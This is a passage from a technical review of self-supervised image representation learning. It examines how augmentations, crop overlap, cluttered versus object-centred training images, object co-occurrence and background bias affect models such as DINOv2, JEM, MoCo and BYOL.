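On X-rays, all three reduced recipes beat Original, by one to one and a half points on average. X-rays have no hue, so hue changes can't explain the gain, but the standard recipe also changes brightness and contrast, which matter in X-rays. On aerial and satellite images, the reduced recipes gain nearly two points on fire risk and stay within one point of Original on land use. Most of these differences are small, but they suggest that the standard recipe is not a safe default for images unlike the photographs used to tune it.

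### Extra samples or learned invariance

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that enforcing invariance matters less than enlarging the dataset artificially. Their evidence supports something narrower.

All four settings keep cropping. In the Crop setting, any two global squares share at least 73% of their area, but a local square covers only 15% of the picture, and the student must still match it to the teacher's view of most of the picture. The experiment therefore never removed the crop invariance that Ericsson and Gouk measured. It tests only invariance to colour, blur, flips and, in the last setting, scale. Moutakanni and colleagues acknowledge keeping the crops and defend them as an alteration that works for almost any kind of data, including graphs and three-dimensional scans. That is an argument that crops are convenient, and it doesn't show whether the network needs the invariance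 they produce.

Shared doesn't fully remove colour invariance either. Its similarity score of 0.64 lies between Original's 0.69 and Crop+Resize's 0.58. A network trained on each dog in many tints may learn to represent those tints similarly, even though the loss never compares them directly. Some of Shared's advantage over Crop+Resize could therefore come from invariance.

The shrinking gap is also hard to attribute to the number of photographs, because the runs on larger collections were five times as long and used different hyperparameters. Researchers built LVD-142M by picking web images that resembled those in existing benchmark datasets, so an equally large set of unselected photographs might give different results.

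The gap between Original and the better of the two crop-only settings widens with the size of the network. It is 0.6 points for the two smallest vision transformers, 1.1 for the large one and 1.5 for the next size up. Moutakanni and colleagues read this as more support for the sample explanation, since a larger network needs more data to avoid overfitting. If they are right, dropping augmentations when training a bigger model is safe only if the dataset grows too. Many specialised collections are tiny by comparison. On the plant photographs that Moummad and colleagues used, augmentation more than doubled the accuracy.

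### When the two views are too alike

Speech gives a cleaner test of the two explanations. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, Lepage and Dehak (2026) trained models with SimCLR, MoCo, DINO and other methods to recognise who is talking. The two views are segments of one recording, and the augmentations add background noise and echo. The paper reports the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the system is equally likely to accept a wrong speaker and to reject the right one.

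| Method | No augmentation (%) | Augmentation (%) | Augmentation, pairs from different recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 23.11 | 9.05 | 3.66 |
| MoCo | 20.27 | 8.49 | 3.73 |
| DINO | 28.91 | 6.04 | 4.71 |
| Trained with speaker labels | 2.33 | 2.95 | – |

Removing augmentation roughly tripled the error on average across five self-supervised methods, but slightly improved the network trained with labels. This suggests that augmentation doesn't help mainly by supplying extra samples, which should have benefited both. Labels already link recordings of one person made in different rooms with different microphones. The self-supervised methods only match segments from the same room and microphone, so they can succeed by recognising the recording instead of the person. Adding noise and echo makes this harder because it partly hides the traces of the room and microphone.

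The last column supports this explanation. Lepage and Dehak used the speaker labels to form pairs from different recordings, and the error fell by about 60% for SimCLR and 56% for MoCo. This changed which segments the network matched without adding any recordings. More data of the same kind wouldn't obviously solve the problem, because the two segments in each new pair would still share a microphone. DINO depends on augmentation more than the other methods here, so the loss function DINOv2 inherited from it can't alone explain DINOv2's small drops in performance. But the training set covers only 5,994 speakers, and nobody has yet run the equivalent of the 142-million-photograph experiment for this task.

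Masked image modelling provides a different test, since masked autoencoders manage without colour changes. Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Swingers*, asked whether such a network could use augmentation to learn invariance. Their method works as follows:

1. Make two views of a photograph, each with its own random resized crop, flip and set of random colour and geometric changes.
2. Hide patches in each view, normally 75% of them, and encode the rest. The encoder also produces a summary token, a single list of numbers for the view as a whole.
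3. Swap the two summary tokens.
4. Rebuild the hidden patches of each view from its own visible patches and the other view's summary.

The summary now helps only if it describes something both views share. A milder version swaps the summaries of only half the photographs.

Fuller and colleagues trained an ordinary masked autoencoder with the same augmentations and number of views as the swap versions. After training each model for 200 passes over ImageNet, they classified each test photograph by the nearest neighbours of its summary token. The ordinary version scored 38.0%, the full swap 39.2% and the half swap 50.3%. The half swap's 12-point gain over the ordinary version therefore comes from combining information across views, not from extra samples.

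When they gave both views the same augmentation, the full swap fell to 11.7% and the half swap to 12.1%. This is a harsher change than Shared in DINOv2 because it also gives both views the same crop. The views then differ only in their hidden patches, so the summary can carry details that identify the particular picture but have little to do with its subject. This result suggests that the networks Moutakanni and colleagues trained could do without colour differences because their views still differed in crop.

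The advantage depends on the test. With a linear probe after 800 passes, the half swap scored 63.9% and the masked autoencoder 65.0%. After fine-tuning, the methods were about equal, and the highest score in the 200-pass comparison, 82.0%, came from the full swap with identical augmentations. A researcher who plans to fine-tune therefore has little reason to prefer independent augmentations.

The most direct challenge to the 2024 conclusion is *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), by Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, which also came from Meta and shares some of the same authors. It introduced JEM, which matches each patch in one view to the patch that covers the same part of the photograph in another. They trained a large vision transformer on ImageNet-22k, removing one ingredient of the views at a time, and measured accuracy on ImageNet and average IoU for segmentation on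 ADE20k, a set of varied scenes.

| Version | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 | 48.1 |
| No local crops | 81.2 | 46.2 |
| No hidden patches | 82.3 | 45.3 |
| No shift between the large crops | 82.8 | 46.6 |
| No independent colour changes | 74.8 | 31.4 |

Trained on the same photographs with the same size of network, DINOv2 loses one point under Shared, while JEM loses eight points and a third of its segmentation score, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Seitzer and colleagues believe that colour changes stop the network from matching patches by pixel-level detail. This is plausible because JEM pairs patches from the same spot, which contain nearly the same pixels unless something alters them. DINOv2 also compares whole crops that show different parts of the scene, which already makes such matching harder.

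These experiments suggest that the need for colour changes depends on how else the two views differ. The method, the size of the dataset and the tuning must matter too, because SimCLR still lost 27.6 points with crops that differ as much as DINOv2's global crops do.

### The views that recent models keep

Newer methods have simplified the training loss much more than the views. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) removed the teacher network and several other devices that prevent collapse, and instead used a single penalty that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. They prove that this distribution is best for a broad range of later tasks. But the network still learns by predicting the representation of one view from another. Balestriero and LeCun take the views as given in their theory and leave the designer to choose ones that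 share the relevant information, such as by cropping, masking, blurring or changing colours.

DINOv3 uses the same mix of global and local crops as DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues also hide 10% to 50% of the patches in about half of the global crops. To help the network handle different image sizes and shapes, they added a step during training that leaves the pixels unchanged but multiplies the patch coordinates given to the network by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.

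JEM keeps the full set of hand-designed augmentations. For each photograph, its training program draws two groups of views, each with one teacher view, one large student view and four small ones, and changes the colours of the student and teacher views independently. It hides at least half of the patches in 80% of the student views. With seven billion parameters and a twelfth as many photographs, JEM slightly outperformed DINOv3 at panoptic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel and separating the individual objects. DINOv3 remained ahead on ImageNet, 89.0% to 86.9%. So at least one of the strongest vision models of late 2026 still relies on hand-designed colour changes, and its designers found them hard to do without.

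For some tasks, other choices matter more than augmentations. DINOv3 recognised 87.5% of traffic signs, while the largest DINOv2 model recognised 78.2%. This improvement is bigger than the one Moutakanni and colleagues got by switching from Original to Crop. A model trained on images with captions reached 94.8%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to DINOv3 being trained without text, which makes it much harder to learn what written characters mean.

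## Training on cluttered scenes and the experiments that disagree

Purushwalkam and Gupta concluded in 2020 that contrastive learning works well largely because two crops of an ImageNet photograph rarely show different objects, such as a couch and a refrigerator. Other researchers have since trained on cluttered photographs with little or no loss in performance, and some got better features from crops that didn't overlap. The researchers tested their features in different ways, which explains much but not all of the disagreement.

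### Whole scenes and single objects

Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo v2 on three sets of roughly equal size: 118,000 whole COCO photographs, 118,000 single objects cropped from COCO along their annotated boxes, and a random 10% of ImageNet. They then tested each network with linear probes, mainly on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. They used both the whole VOC photographs and single objects cropped from them.

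The Pascal scores are mean average precision. For each kind of object, a classifier ranks the test pictures by how likely they are to contain that object, and it scores well if the pictures that contain the object come first. The ImageNet scores are ordinary accuracy.

| Training images | Whole Pascal photographs | Single Pascal objects | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole COCO photographs | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
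| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on whole scenes gives the best score on whole Pascal photographs and the worst on single objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta argue that whole photographs hide confusion between objects that often appear together. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs with a sofa and 100 with a television, including 80 with both. A network that can't tell sofas from televisions would put all 120 photographs at the top of its ranking for televisions. Since 100 of them contain a television, its average precision would be about 0.83. If the test instead crops each object into its own image, the network has to rank 100 sofas and 100 televisions that it can't tell apart, and its average precision drops to about 0.5.

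But a network trained on cut-out objects may also do better on cut-out objects because the test pictures look like its training pictures. To check this, Purushwalkam and Gupta selected whole Pascal photographs that contain either a table or a chair but not both, and tested how well the features separated the two. The network trained on cut-out objects still scored higher, 74.9 to 73.6. This supports their argument, because the format of the test pictures favoured the network trained on whole photographs. However, the lead is only 1.3 points, compared with 3.4 on single objects, and it comes from one pair of categories. The classifier could also use the rest of the room to predict which piece of furniture was present.

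The ImageNet scores are another reason for caution. ImageNet's pictures are centred on objects but not tightly cut out, and when models were tested on them, training on cut-out objects beat training on whole scenes by just 0.6 points. The amount of training data mattered far more than clutter. MoCo v2 scored 90.0 on single Pascal objects when trained on all of ImageNet, 16 points more than when trained on a tenth of it.

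*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) helps separate the effects of clutter and subject matter. It compares small ResNet-18 networks trained on COCO with ordinary crops, on COCO with crops guided by the annotated object boxes, and on a tenth of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for MoCo v2 and BYOL.

| Training | COCO objects: MoCo v2 / BYOL (%) | CIFAR-10: MoCo v2 / BYOL (%) | Pet breeds: MoCo v2 / BYOL (%) |
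|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary crops | 67.4 / 67.7 | 66.8 / 67.8 | 45.4 / 52.9 |
| COCO, crops guided to objects | 71.6 / 76.6 | 78.0 / 81.2 | 48.7 / 59.8 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 66.3 / 69.0 | 75.3 / 78.5 | 64.2 / 70.2 |

Guiding the crops to objects raises every score, and on CIFAR-10 it moves the result from more than eight points behind ImageNet to ahead of it. Ordinary cropping of cluttered scenes therefore seems to lower accuracy on single objects. On pet breeds, though, MoCo v2 starts almost 19 points behind ImageNet, and guided crops recover only about three of them. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes and COCO has one, which probably explains most of the remaining gap. ImageNet's lead on pets is therefore weak evidence that clutter harms training.

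### The 2021 reply

Van Gansbeke and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained MoCo v2 with a ResNet-50 for 400 passes over 118,000 photographs from each of ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, and ran linear probes on seven datasets. The Pascal scores are again mean average precision, and the others are accuracy.

| Linear probe | ImageNet | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
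| Pet breeds | 68.9 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| Car models | 35.9 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Food | 62.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Places | 45.0 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 50.0 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 75.8 | 80.9 | 75.9 |

Training on ImageNet gives better results on the first four tests, whose pictures mostly show one object, and training on COCO does on the three that use whole scenes. Van Gansbeke and colleagues conclude that, for linear probes, the training and test photographs should either both centre on objects or both show rich scenes.

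Purushwalkam and Gupta also found COCO ahead on whole Pascal photographs and attributed its lead to objects that appear together, so COCO's five-point lead on Pascal doesn't refute the 2020 argument. Clutter alone probably doesn't explain the lead, since OpenImages has even more objects per photograph than COCO but beats ImageNet by only 0.1 points. COCO's categories include all 20 of Pascal's, so similar subject matter may be a better explanation.

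After fine-tuning, models pretrained on COCO did at least as well as those pretrained on ImageNet. Both scored 53.0 at object detection on Pascal, and their average IoU at segmentation was nearly the same, at 69.1 for COCO and 68.9 for ImageNet. COCO was ahead at segmenting indoor scenes, 39.3 to 37.7, and led to slightly smaller errors in estimating depth. Anyone who plans to fine-tune for tasks like these has little reason to avoid pretraining on photographs of cluttered scenes.

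However, fine-tuning can hide large differences between backbones. *Beyond Instance Consistency* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a control in which every positive pair came from two unrelated photographs. With MoCo v2 on COCO, this cut linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.0% to 12.4%. But when the same backbone was fine-tuned for detection on Pascal, the score fell only from 73.3 to 70.5, compared with 53.6 for a detector that started from random weights. If fine-tuning can compensate for unrelated positive pairs, it can probably also compensate for some confusion between sofas and televisions.

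This tolerance has limits. When Qin and colleagues repeated the control with DINO and a small vision transformer, the fine-tuned detector's score fell from 74.9 to 53.3, below the 58.6 of a detector trained from random weights. Van Gansbeke and colleagues used only MoCo with ResNets, and they list other methods and transformers as open questions.

### Crops that overlap but show different objects

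Van Gansbeke and colleagues also challenged the idea that cropping often pairs different objects. They measured the IoU between the two crops of a photograph and confirmed that the default settings rarely produce a pair with no overlap. They then trained on COCO using only pairs whose IoU was below a limit, which they set at 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Lower limits made the crops harder to match and raised the training loss, but results on street segmentation, Pascal classification and tracking objects through video changed little.

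They attribute this to properties that any two parts of a photograph share, such as the camera's viewpoint and the colours, which a network can learn from even when the crops barely overlap. But all three tests use scenes with several objects or a wide background. None uses cut-out objects like Pascal's, which would make confusion between neighbouring objects easier to detect.

Overlap also doesn't guarantee that two crops show the same thing. In a photograph 600 pixels wide and 400 high, a couch might fill the left 240 pixels and a refrigerator the right 240, with 120 pixels of bare wall between them. If one crop takes the left 360 pixels and the other takes the right 360, each covers 60% of the photograph, in a shape that the default settings allow, and their IoU is 0.2. But one crop is two-thirds couch, the other is two-thirds refrigerator, and they share only the wall. A large crop can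 even contain all of a small one and still show mostly something else.

Such mismatches seem common enough to matter. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) estimate that about 15% of crop pairs show different kinds of things even on ImageNet, with a minimum crop area of 8%. Few pairs at that setting have crops small enough to avoid overlapping, so many of the mismatched pairs probably do overlap.

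Larger crops overlap more but contain more objects. *CODI* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, notes in its limitations section that when a scene has many objects, the single output that summarises a view can mix the meanings of several of them. The outputs for two large crops of a kitchen may match while the network learns little about the refrigerator as a separate object.

### Crops with no overlap

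Qin and colleagues removed the overlap altogether. They trained MoCo v2 for 100 passes over COCO with several rules for choosing the two crops. In one setting, the first crop closely framed an annotated object and the second showed background; in another, both showed background. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the average precision of a detector fine-tuned on Pascal.

| How the two crops are chosen | CIFAR-100 (%) | Pascal detection |
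|---|---|---|
| Default, 20–100% of the photograph | 47.0 | 73.3 |
| Default sizes, no overlap | 48.5 | 74.6 |
| Object and background, no overlap | 54.8 | 74.2 |
| Background only, no overlap | 49.5 | 74.7 |
| Larger, 40–100% | 43.6 | 72.1 |
| Smaller, 8–40% | 48.3 | 74.6 |
| Smaller, no overlap | 47.3 | 73.9 |

All three settings that keep the default crop sizes but prevent the crops from overlapping beat the default. Pairing an object with its background gains almost eight points on CIFAR-100, although by the 2020 argument it should be one of the worst pairs to learn from. Qin and colleagues conclude that the two crops don't need to show the same object, as long as they come from the same photograph. Like Van Gansbeke and colleagues, they suggest that the network learns from shared background patterns, viewpoint and colour.

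These results show that mismatched crops don't ruin training, but the reasons for the gains are less clear. In the object-and-background setting, one crop always frames an object closely, with an IoU above 0.8 between the crop and a human-drawn box. The network therefore regularly trains on well-framed single objects, much like the pictures in CIFAR-100. The gain could come from this framing rather than from matching objects with backgrounds.

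The background crops aren't necessarily free of objects either. Qin and colleagues count a crop as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.1. A crop covering 20% of the photograph can therefore count as background even if it contains an entire cup that covers 1%, because their IoU is only 0.05. COCO also labels just 80 kinds of object, so a background crop could show an object of some other kind.

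Ruling out overlap also makes the crops smaller on average. In a square photograph, two square crops that each cover at least 20% can avoid overlapping only if neither covers more than about 31%. With the narrowest shapes that the usual settings allow, one of them can reach about 50%, while the default range goes up to 100%. Smaller crops that could overlap did just as well at detection, scoring 74.6, so size alone might account for much of the benefit.

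These changes can also help with uncluttered photographs. Qin and colleagues found similar gains on ImageNet-100, a set of about 128,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. On chest X-rays, removing the overlap improved disease classification by about two points. Tian and colleagues' theory of good views allows for the default crops being too alike. If they are, making them less alike could help with any kind of picture.

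If clutter made crops without overlap less useful, the gain from removing overlap between crops should be smaller on COCO than on ImageNet-100. The gain was smaller on four of the five classification tests with MoCo v2, but larger on four of the five with DINO, so the results don't consistently show that clutter has this effect.

The best crop size seems to depend on the photographs. On COCO, Qin and colleagues used 8–40% because it suited the average size of the annotated objects. On ImageNet-100, they tried six ranges, and 18–90% gave the best detection scores. That range improved detection on Pascal by 0.6 points, while 8–40% scored slightly below the default. They chose 18–90% using the same detection tests they reported, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high.

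The COCO gains shrank with longer training but did not disappear. After 400 passes, the default crops scored 78.7 on detection, smaller crops 79.8 and crops without overlap 80.0. Training four times as long improved the default by more than five points, so a researcher with a weak model may gain more from training longer than from changing the crops.

Combining smaller crops with no overlap worked less well than either change alone, which suggests that crops can become too different. To predict the best amount of difference before training, Qin and colleagues compare two views as follows:

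1. They divide each view into patches and run the patches through a pretrained network, which gives features x_i for one view and y_j for the other.
2. They find the cheapest way to match the two sets, where the cost of matching two patches is one minus the cosine similarity of their features. One patch can be split among several partners, and P_ij is the share that goes from patch i to patch j.
3. They add up the similarities of the matched patches:

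$$S = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

The method is based on the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, but higher values of S mean that the views are more alike. With one way of dividing the views, default COCO crops scored 0.69 and crops without overlap scored 0.43. Accuracy was highest at intermediate scores and fell towards both ends. The measure takes little compute, since a thousandth of the dataset gave almost the same scores as all of it. But Qin and colleagues fitted this pattern to settings they had already tested, so it is not yet known whether the score can be used to find a good new one.

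### Training images for robots

Robot learning provides stronger evidence that scene-rich photographs can hurt. In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers of one size on 241,000 images from each of four sources: ImageNet, COCO, the web, and first-person videos. The training methods included DINO, MAE and iBOT, which extends DINO by also predicting hidden patches.

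Wen and colleagues then froze each network and trained a small control program on top of its features to imitate 25 demonstrations of each of 13 simulated tasks, such as opening a cabinet or picking an object from a bin. The program's only input was the camera image, so all its information about where things were had to come from the features.

DINO and iBOT did best overall, usually after training on ImageNet. Training on COCO substantially reduced their success at handling objects. MAE, which doesn't match crops, also did worse after training on COCO, so matching crops of different objects can't be the whole explanation. iBOT did well at segmentation on ADE20K after training on scene-rich images, which agrees with Van Gansbeke and colleagues' finding that the best training images depend on the task.

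To find out why performance fell, Wen and colleagues measured what they call objectness. They took the network's attention maps, which show how strongly it weights each patch when it summarises an image. For each object in Pascal, they picked the map that fitted best and computed its IoU with the object. This score correlated with success at the robot tasks at 0.72, so it accounts for about half of the variation in success.

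The correlation doesn't show that objectness causes the success. Wen and colleagues proposed a method, SlotMIM, to improve objectness on cluttered images, and some of its variants go against the trend. When they doubled the number of groups SlotMIM can sort image patches into, objectness fell from 43.9 to 42.8 but the success rate rose from 74.8% to 78.4%. Finer groups may help a robot even when they match whole objects less closely, because a robot opening a cabinet needs to find the handle.

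Increasing the training set from 241,000 images to 1.28 million made the manipulation results worse for most methods, including DINO and iBOT, but not for MAE. The decline occurred with both object-centred and scene-rich images, so clutter can't be the main cause. Wen and colleagues suspect that methods which pull similar content together discard the fine detail a robot needs for grasping, and that more data makes this worse. MAE keeps more of that detail because it has to rebuild pixels. Their explanation fits Ericsson and Gouk's finding that training on crops makes features worse for locating points on a face. But the larger runs also made 400 passes over the data instead of 800, so the extra data may not fully explain the decline.

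A model trained on more images can do worse on some robot tasks and better on others. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, succeeded at 38.8% of one set of manipulation tasks, compared with 73.3% for VC-1, a masked autoencoder trained for robots on 5.6 million images. But DINOv2 did better on a set of kitchen tasks, 64.0% to 58.1%, and at finding a named kind of object in an unfamiliar building, 65.8% to 55.4%. That search depends heavily on recognising the object, while grasping depends more on exact position.

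### Evaluation, architecture and scale

Some of the disagreement remains even when the test photographs are the same, because the result depends on whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned. Wen and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet classification. With linear probes, which keep the backbone frozen, every existing method trained on COCO, web images or first-person video did worse than the best ones trained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, BEiT and another masked image model did best when they had trained on COCO, and both MAE and DINO did better with web images than with ImageNet. Cluttered images can therefore give a network a good starting point for recognising single objects, even if a linear classifier can't make full use of the features.

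Differences in how the models were tested help to reconcile the 2020 and 2021 papers. Purushwalkam and Gupta froze the backbone and tested single objects, and Van Gansbeke and colleagues also found that COCO did worse than ImageNet in that setting. Most of the evidence that training on scene-rich images does no harm comes from fine-tuning. The robot tests used frozen backbones too, although the part that combined the patches was trainable. Linear probes also keep the backbone frozen, and they favoured COCO for scenes, so freezing doesn't always favour ImageNet.

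The choice between a ResNet and a transformer explains less of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues found that, with default crops, models trained on ImageNet-100 scored higher on pet breeds than models trained on COCO, by 5.5 points with MoCo v2 and a ResNet and by 9.4 points with DINO and a transformer. After fine-tuning for detection on Pascal, the lead was under one point in both cases. The training method and backbone changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but both combinations show the same pattern.

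The effect of scale is harder to settle. Van Gansbeke and colleagues enlarged their ImageNet and OpenImages sets from 118,000 to 944,000 photographs. After fine-tuning, models trained on the two sets still had similar scores, with ImageNet 1.4 points ahead at segmenting Pascal and OpenImages half a point ahead on street scenes. In the video-tracking test, which kept the features frozen, OpenImages began ahead, 64.8 to 63.5, but gained only 0.2 points from eight times as many photographs, while ImageNet gained 2.6 and finished in front. Results from one benchmark may not mean much, but they suggest that fine-tuning could also hide differences in how much models gain from more photographs of each kind.

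Lao (2026), in *Position*, plots linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for DINO and its successors against the size of the training set. Accuracy rises with more object-centred images but drops when the training images are more generic. An ImageNet probe favours object-centred training, so the drop doesn't show that the features got worse for other purposes. DINOv2's success doesn't settle whether cluttered training images make features worse either, because its web images were selected and don't represent ordinary cluttered scenes.

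Existing comparisons leave open whether a network trained on more scenes eventually learns to separate objects that often appear together, or associates them more strongly. Purushwalkam and Gupta used about 118,000 scenes in their 2020 comparison, and larger comparisons since then have mostly tested other abilities. A direct test would repeat the 2020 comparison with tens of millions of unselected scenes, then test the network on sofas and televisions cut out of their rooms.

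## Object co-occurrence, backgrounds and memorised associations

When one crop of a photograph shows a sofa and the other shows a television, a network trained to match the two crops can learn that sofas and televisions often appear together. It can also learn to recognise sofas by the room around them, and then miss a sofa in a field. Or it can memorise that this particular sofa stood opposite this particular television, which doesn't help it with any other photograph. Researchers have measured all three effects, mostly in networks trained on ImageNet.

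### How often two crops disagree

Aubret and colleagues reached their estimate of 15% mismatched crop pairs on ImageNet by running a pretrained ResNet-50 classifier on a million pairs. Their higher count of mismatches includes every pair whose crops get different labels, and their lower count includes only pairs where each crop's label is missing from the classifier's top five guesses for the other crop.

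These counts are meant as upper and lower bounds, but classifier errors can make both wrong. A ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of whole ImageNet photographs, and a small crop gives it less information. It might label one patch of fur a husky and another a malamute, although both belong to the same dog. The lower count leaves out most confusions between similar breeds, but it still includes wild guesses about nearly empty crops.

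The classifier's errors can also hide mismatches. It may label a patch of water "black swan" because swans in its training photographs were usually on water, so a crop of water and a crop of the swan would count as a match. It also has no label for grass or sky. The 15% is therefore rough, and the rate is probably higher in scene-rich images.

### Co-occurrence in the projection head

To find out whether these pairs affect what a network learns, Aubret and colleagues cut objects out of their backgrounds, using photographs from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. They then compared each network's features with the contents of real scenes:

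1. They averaged the features over all cut-outs of each kind of object and computed the cosine similarity for every pair of kinds.
2. They counted how often each pair of kinds appears together in COCO photographs.
3. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

A cut-out fork has no plate beside it. If the network still gives forks and plates similar features, it must have linked them during training, unless they look alike. The table gives tau multiplied by 100 for 53 kinds of object.

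| Network | Backbone | Best layer of the projection head |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 13.7 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| MoCo v3, transformer | 6.5 | 14.8 |
| DINO, transformer | 9.0 | 33.4 |

The projection head matches the co-occurrence ranking much better than the backbone in every network. Choosing the best of several head layers favours the head a little, but Aubret and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked more layers of the backbone. The head did worse than the backbone on another test with DINO, where a cut-out was closest to another of the same kind 92.9% of the time in the backbone and 86.0% of the time in the last layer of the head.

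The difference is less clear for LVIS, which has far more kinds of object. Across 1,002 kinds, the backbones score between 37 and 44. VICReg's head adds 12 points, DINO's adds between three and four, and BYOL's scores slightly below its backbone. So the backbones do contain information about which objects appear together, at least when the comparison includes many kinds.

These results make the confusion between sofas and televisions less worrying than Purushwalkam and Gupta feared in 2020, because much of it seems to be in the part of the network that researchers discard. But these networks were trained on ImageNet. Training on COCO would expose a network to many more mismatched pairs, and its backbone might absorb more of the confusion.

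### When mismatched pairs help

Networks whose heads matched COCO's co-occurrences more closely also tended to classify ImageNet better (correlation 0.78). Better-trained networks might simply do better at both, so Aubret and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They randomly sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 300 artificial contexts of three or four classes each, so boats and elephants could share a context. During training, the second picture of a positive pair had a set probability of coming from a different class in the same context.

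At a probability of 0.3, this raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 5.5 points after 100 passes over the data. Accuracy fell at higher probabilities, and DINO collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9. With the probability fixed at 0.3, dividing the classes into more, smaller contexts helped.

Mismatched pairs can therefore help as well as harm. Boats and elephants look nothing alike, but if many elephant photographs are paired with boats, pulling each elephant towards the boats also pulls the elephants together, much as shared crops link photographs of one class in the graph account. Smaller contexts make the partners more predictable, which would explain why smaller contexts work better. The need for predictable partners would also explain why accuracy collapsed when Qin and colleagues paired unrelated photographs at random, since those pairs had no pattern to learn.

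However, building these contexts requires ImageNet's labels. The pairs contain information about which of 300 small groups of classes each photograph belongs to, and this extra supervision could account for much of the gain. Objects also co-occur less regularly in ordinary crops, where a chair may appear with a table, a bed, a dog or a television. The experiment shows that regular co-occurrence can help a network learn categories, but not that the clutter in COCO does.

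ImageNet accuracy is also an easy test for this kind of training, because the network only has to classify the main object. Sunagad and colleagues found that training on pairs from different photographs of the same class made the network much worse at matching corresponding points on objects.

### Recognising objects by their backgrounds

In *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, Mo, Kang and colleagues distinguish contextual bias, which links different objects such as giraffes and zebras, from background bias, which links an object to its surroundings. Background bias can arise even when both crops show the same zebra, because both also show the savanna and the network can match them by the grass alone.

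The standard test for background bias is ImageNet-9, also called the Background Challenge, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. Its makers cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version the new background comes from the same class, and in another it comes from a random photograph. The drop in accuracy between the two is the background gap:

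$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

Both versions contain pasted objects, so clumsy pasting alone shouldn't create a gap.

In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) ran this test on ResNet-50 networks trained on all of ImageNet. They also used a version in which every background comes from the next class in the list, so the background is always misleading.

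| Network | Same class (%) | Random (%) | Next class (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 86.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 7.3 |
| MoCo v2 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 67.0 | 11.1 |
| SwAV | 82.2 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 10.9 |
| BYOL | 86.2 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 6.6 |

MoCo v2 and SwAV depend on backgrounds more than the label-trained network does, but BYOL depends on them slightly less, so matching views doesn't always increase this dependence. Longer training didn't eliminate it. When Ryali and colleagues increased BYOL's training from 300 to 1,000 passes, its gap grew from 6.6 to 9.1 points. With longer training, SwAV's gap rose by half a point and MoCo v2's fell by about one.

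Mo and colleagues found gaps of about 21 points for both MoCo v2 and BYOL. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and trained it only on the ImageNet-9 photographs. Either change could explain why the gaps were much larger.

A gap also depends on the classifier. The linear classifier learns from ordinary photographs, where the background helps predict the class, so it will use background features if the backbone provides them. It may also underuse good object features that the backbone contains.

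### Changing the background during training

Ryali and colleagues tried to reduce background bias with three new augmentations. Each relies on a saliency detector, a network that estimates which pixels belong to the main object. They trained the detector without human labels.

- Background removal replaces the background with a uniform shade of grey.
- Random backgrounds replace it with the background of another photograph.
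- Background swaps give the two views of an object different random backgrounds, then add a negative that shows a different picture on the first view's background.

With the swaps, a network that matches by background wrongly separates the two views of the object and pulls the first view towards the negative. The program applies these changes to only a fraction of the views, since a network that never sees natural photographs would do worse on them later.

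Background swaps reduced MoCo v2's gap from 11.1 points to 3.8 and raised its accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 67.0% to 82.2%, well above the label-trained network. Random backgrounds reduced BYOL's gap from 6.6 to 4.6. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy rose too, from 67.7% to 69.5% for MoCo v2 and from 72.7% to 73.9% for BYOL. MoCo v2 gained four points when the linear classifier was trained with only 1% of ImageNet's labels.

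A smaller experiment by Ryali and colleagues helps explain these gains. Putting grey backgrounds on only one of MoCo's two views barely changed accuracy, from 67.7% to 67.8%, but putting them on both raised it to 69.3%. MoCo reuses the second views as negatives, so with grey backgrounds in both views, the network often has to tell one grey view from another. The background doesn't help with this, so the network has to use the object.

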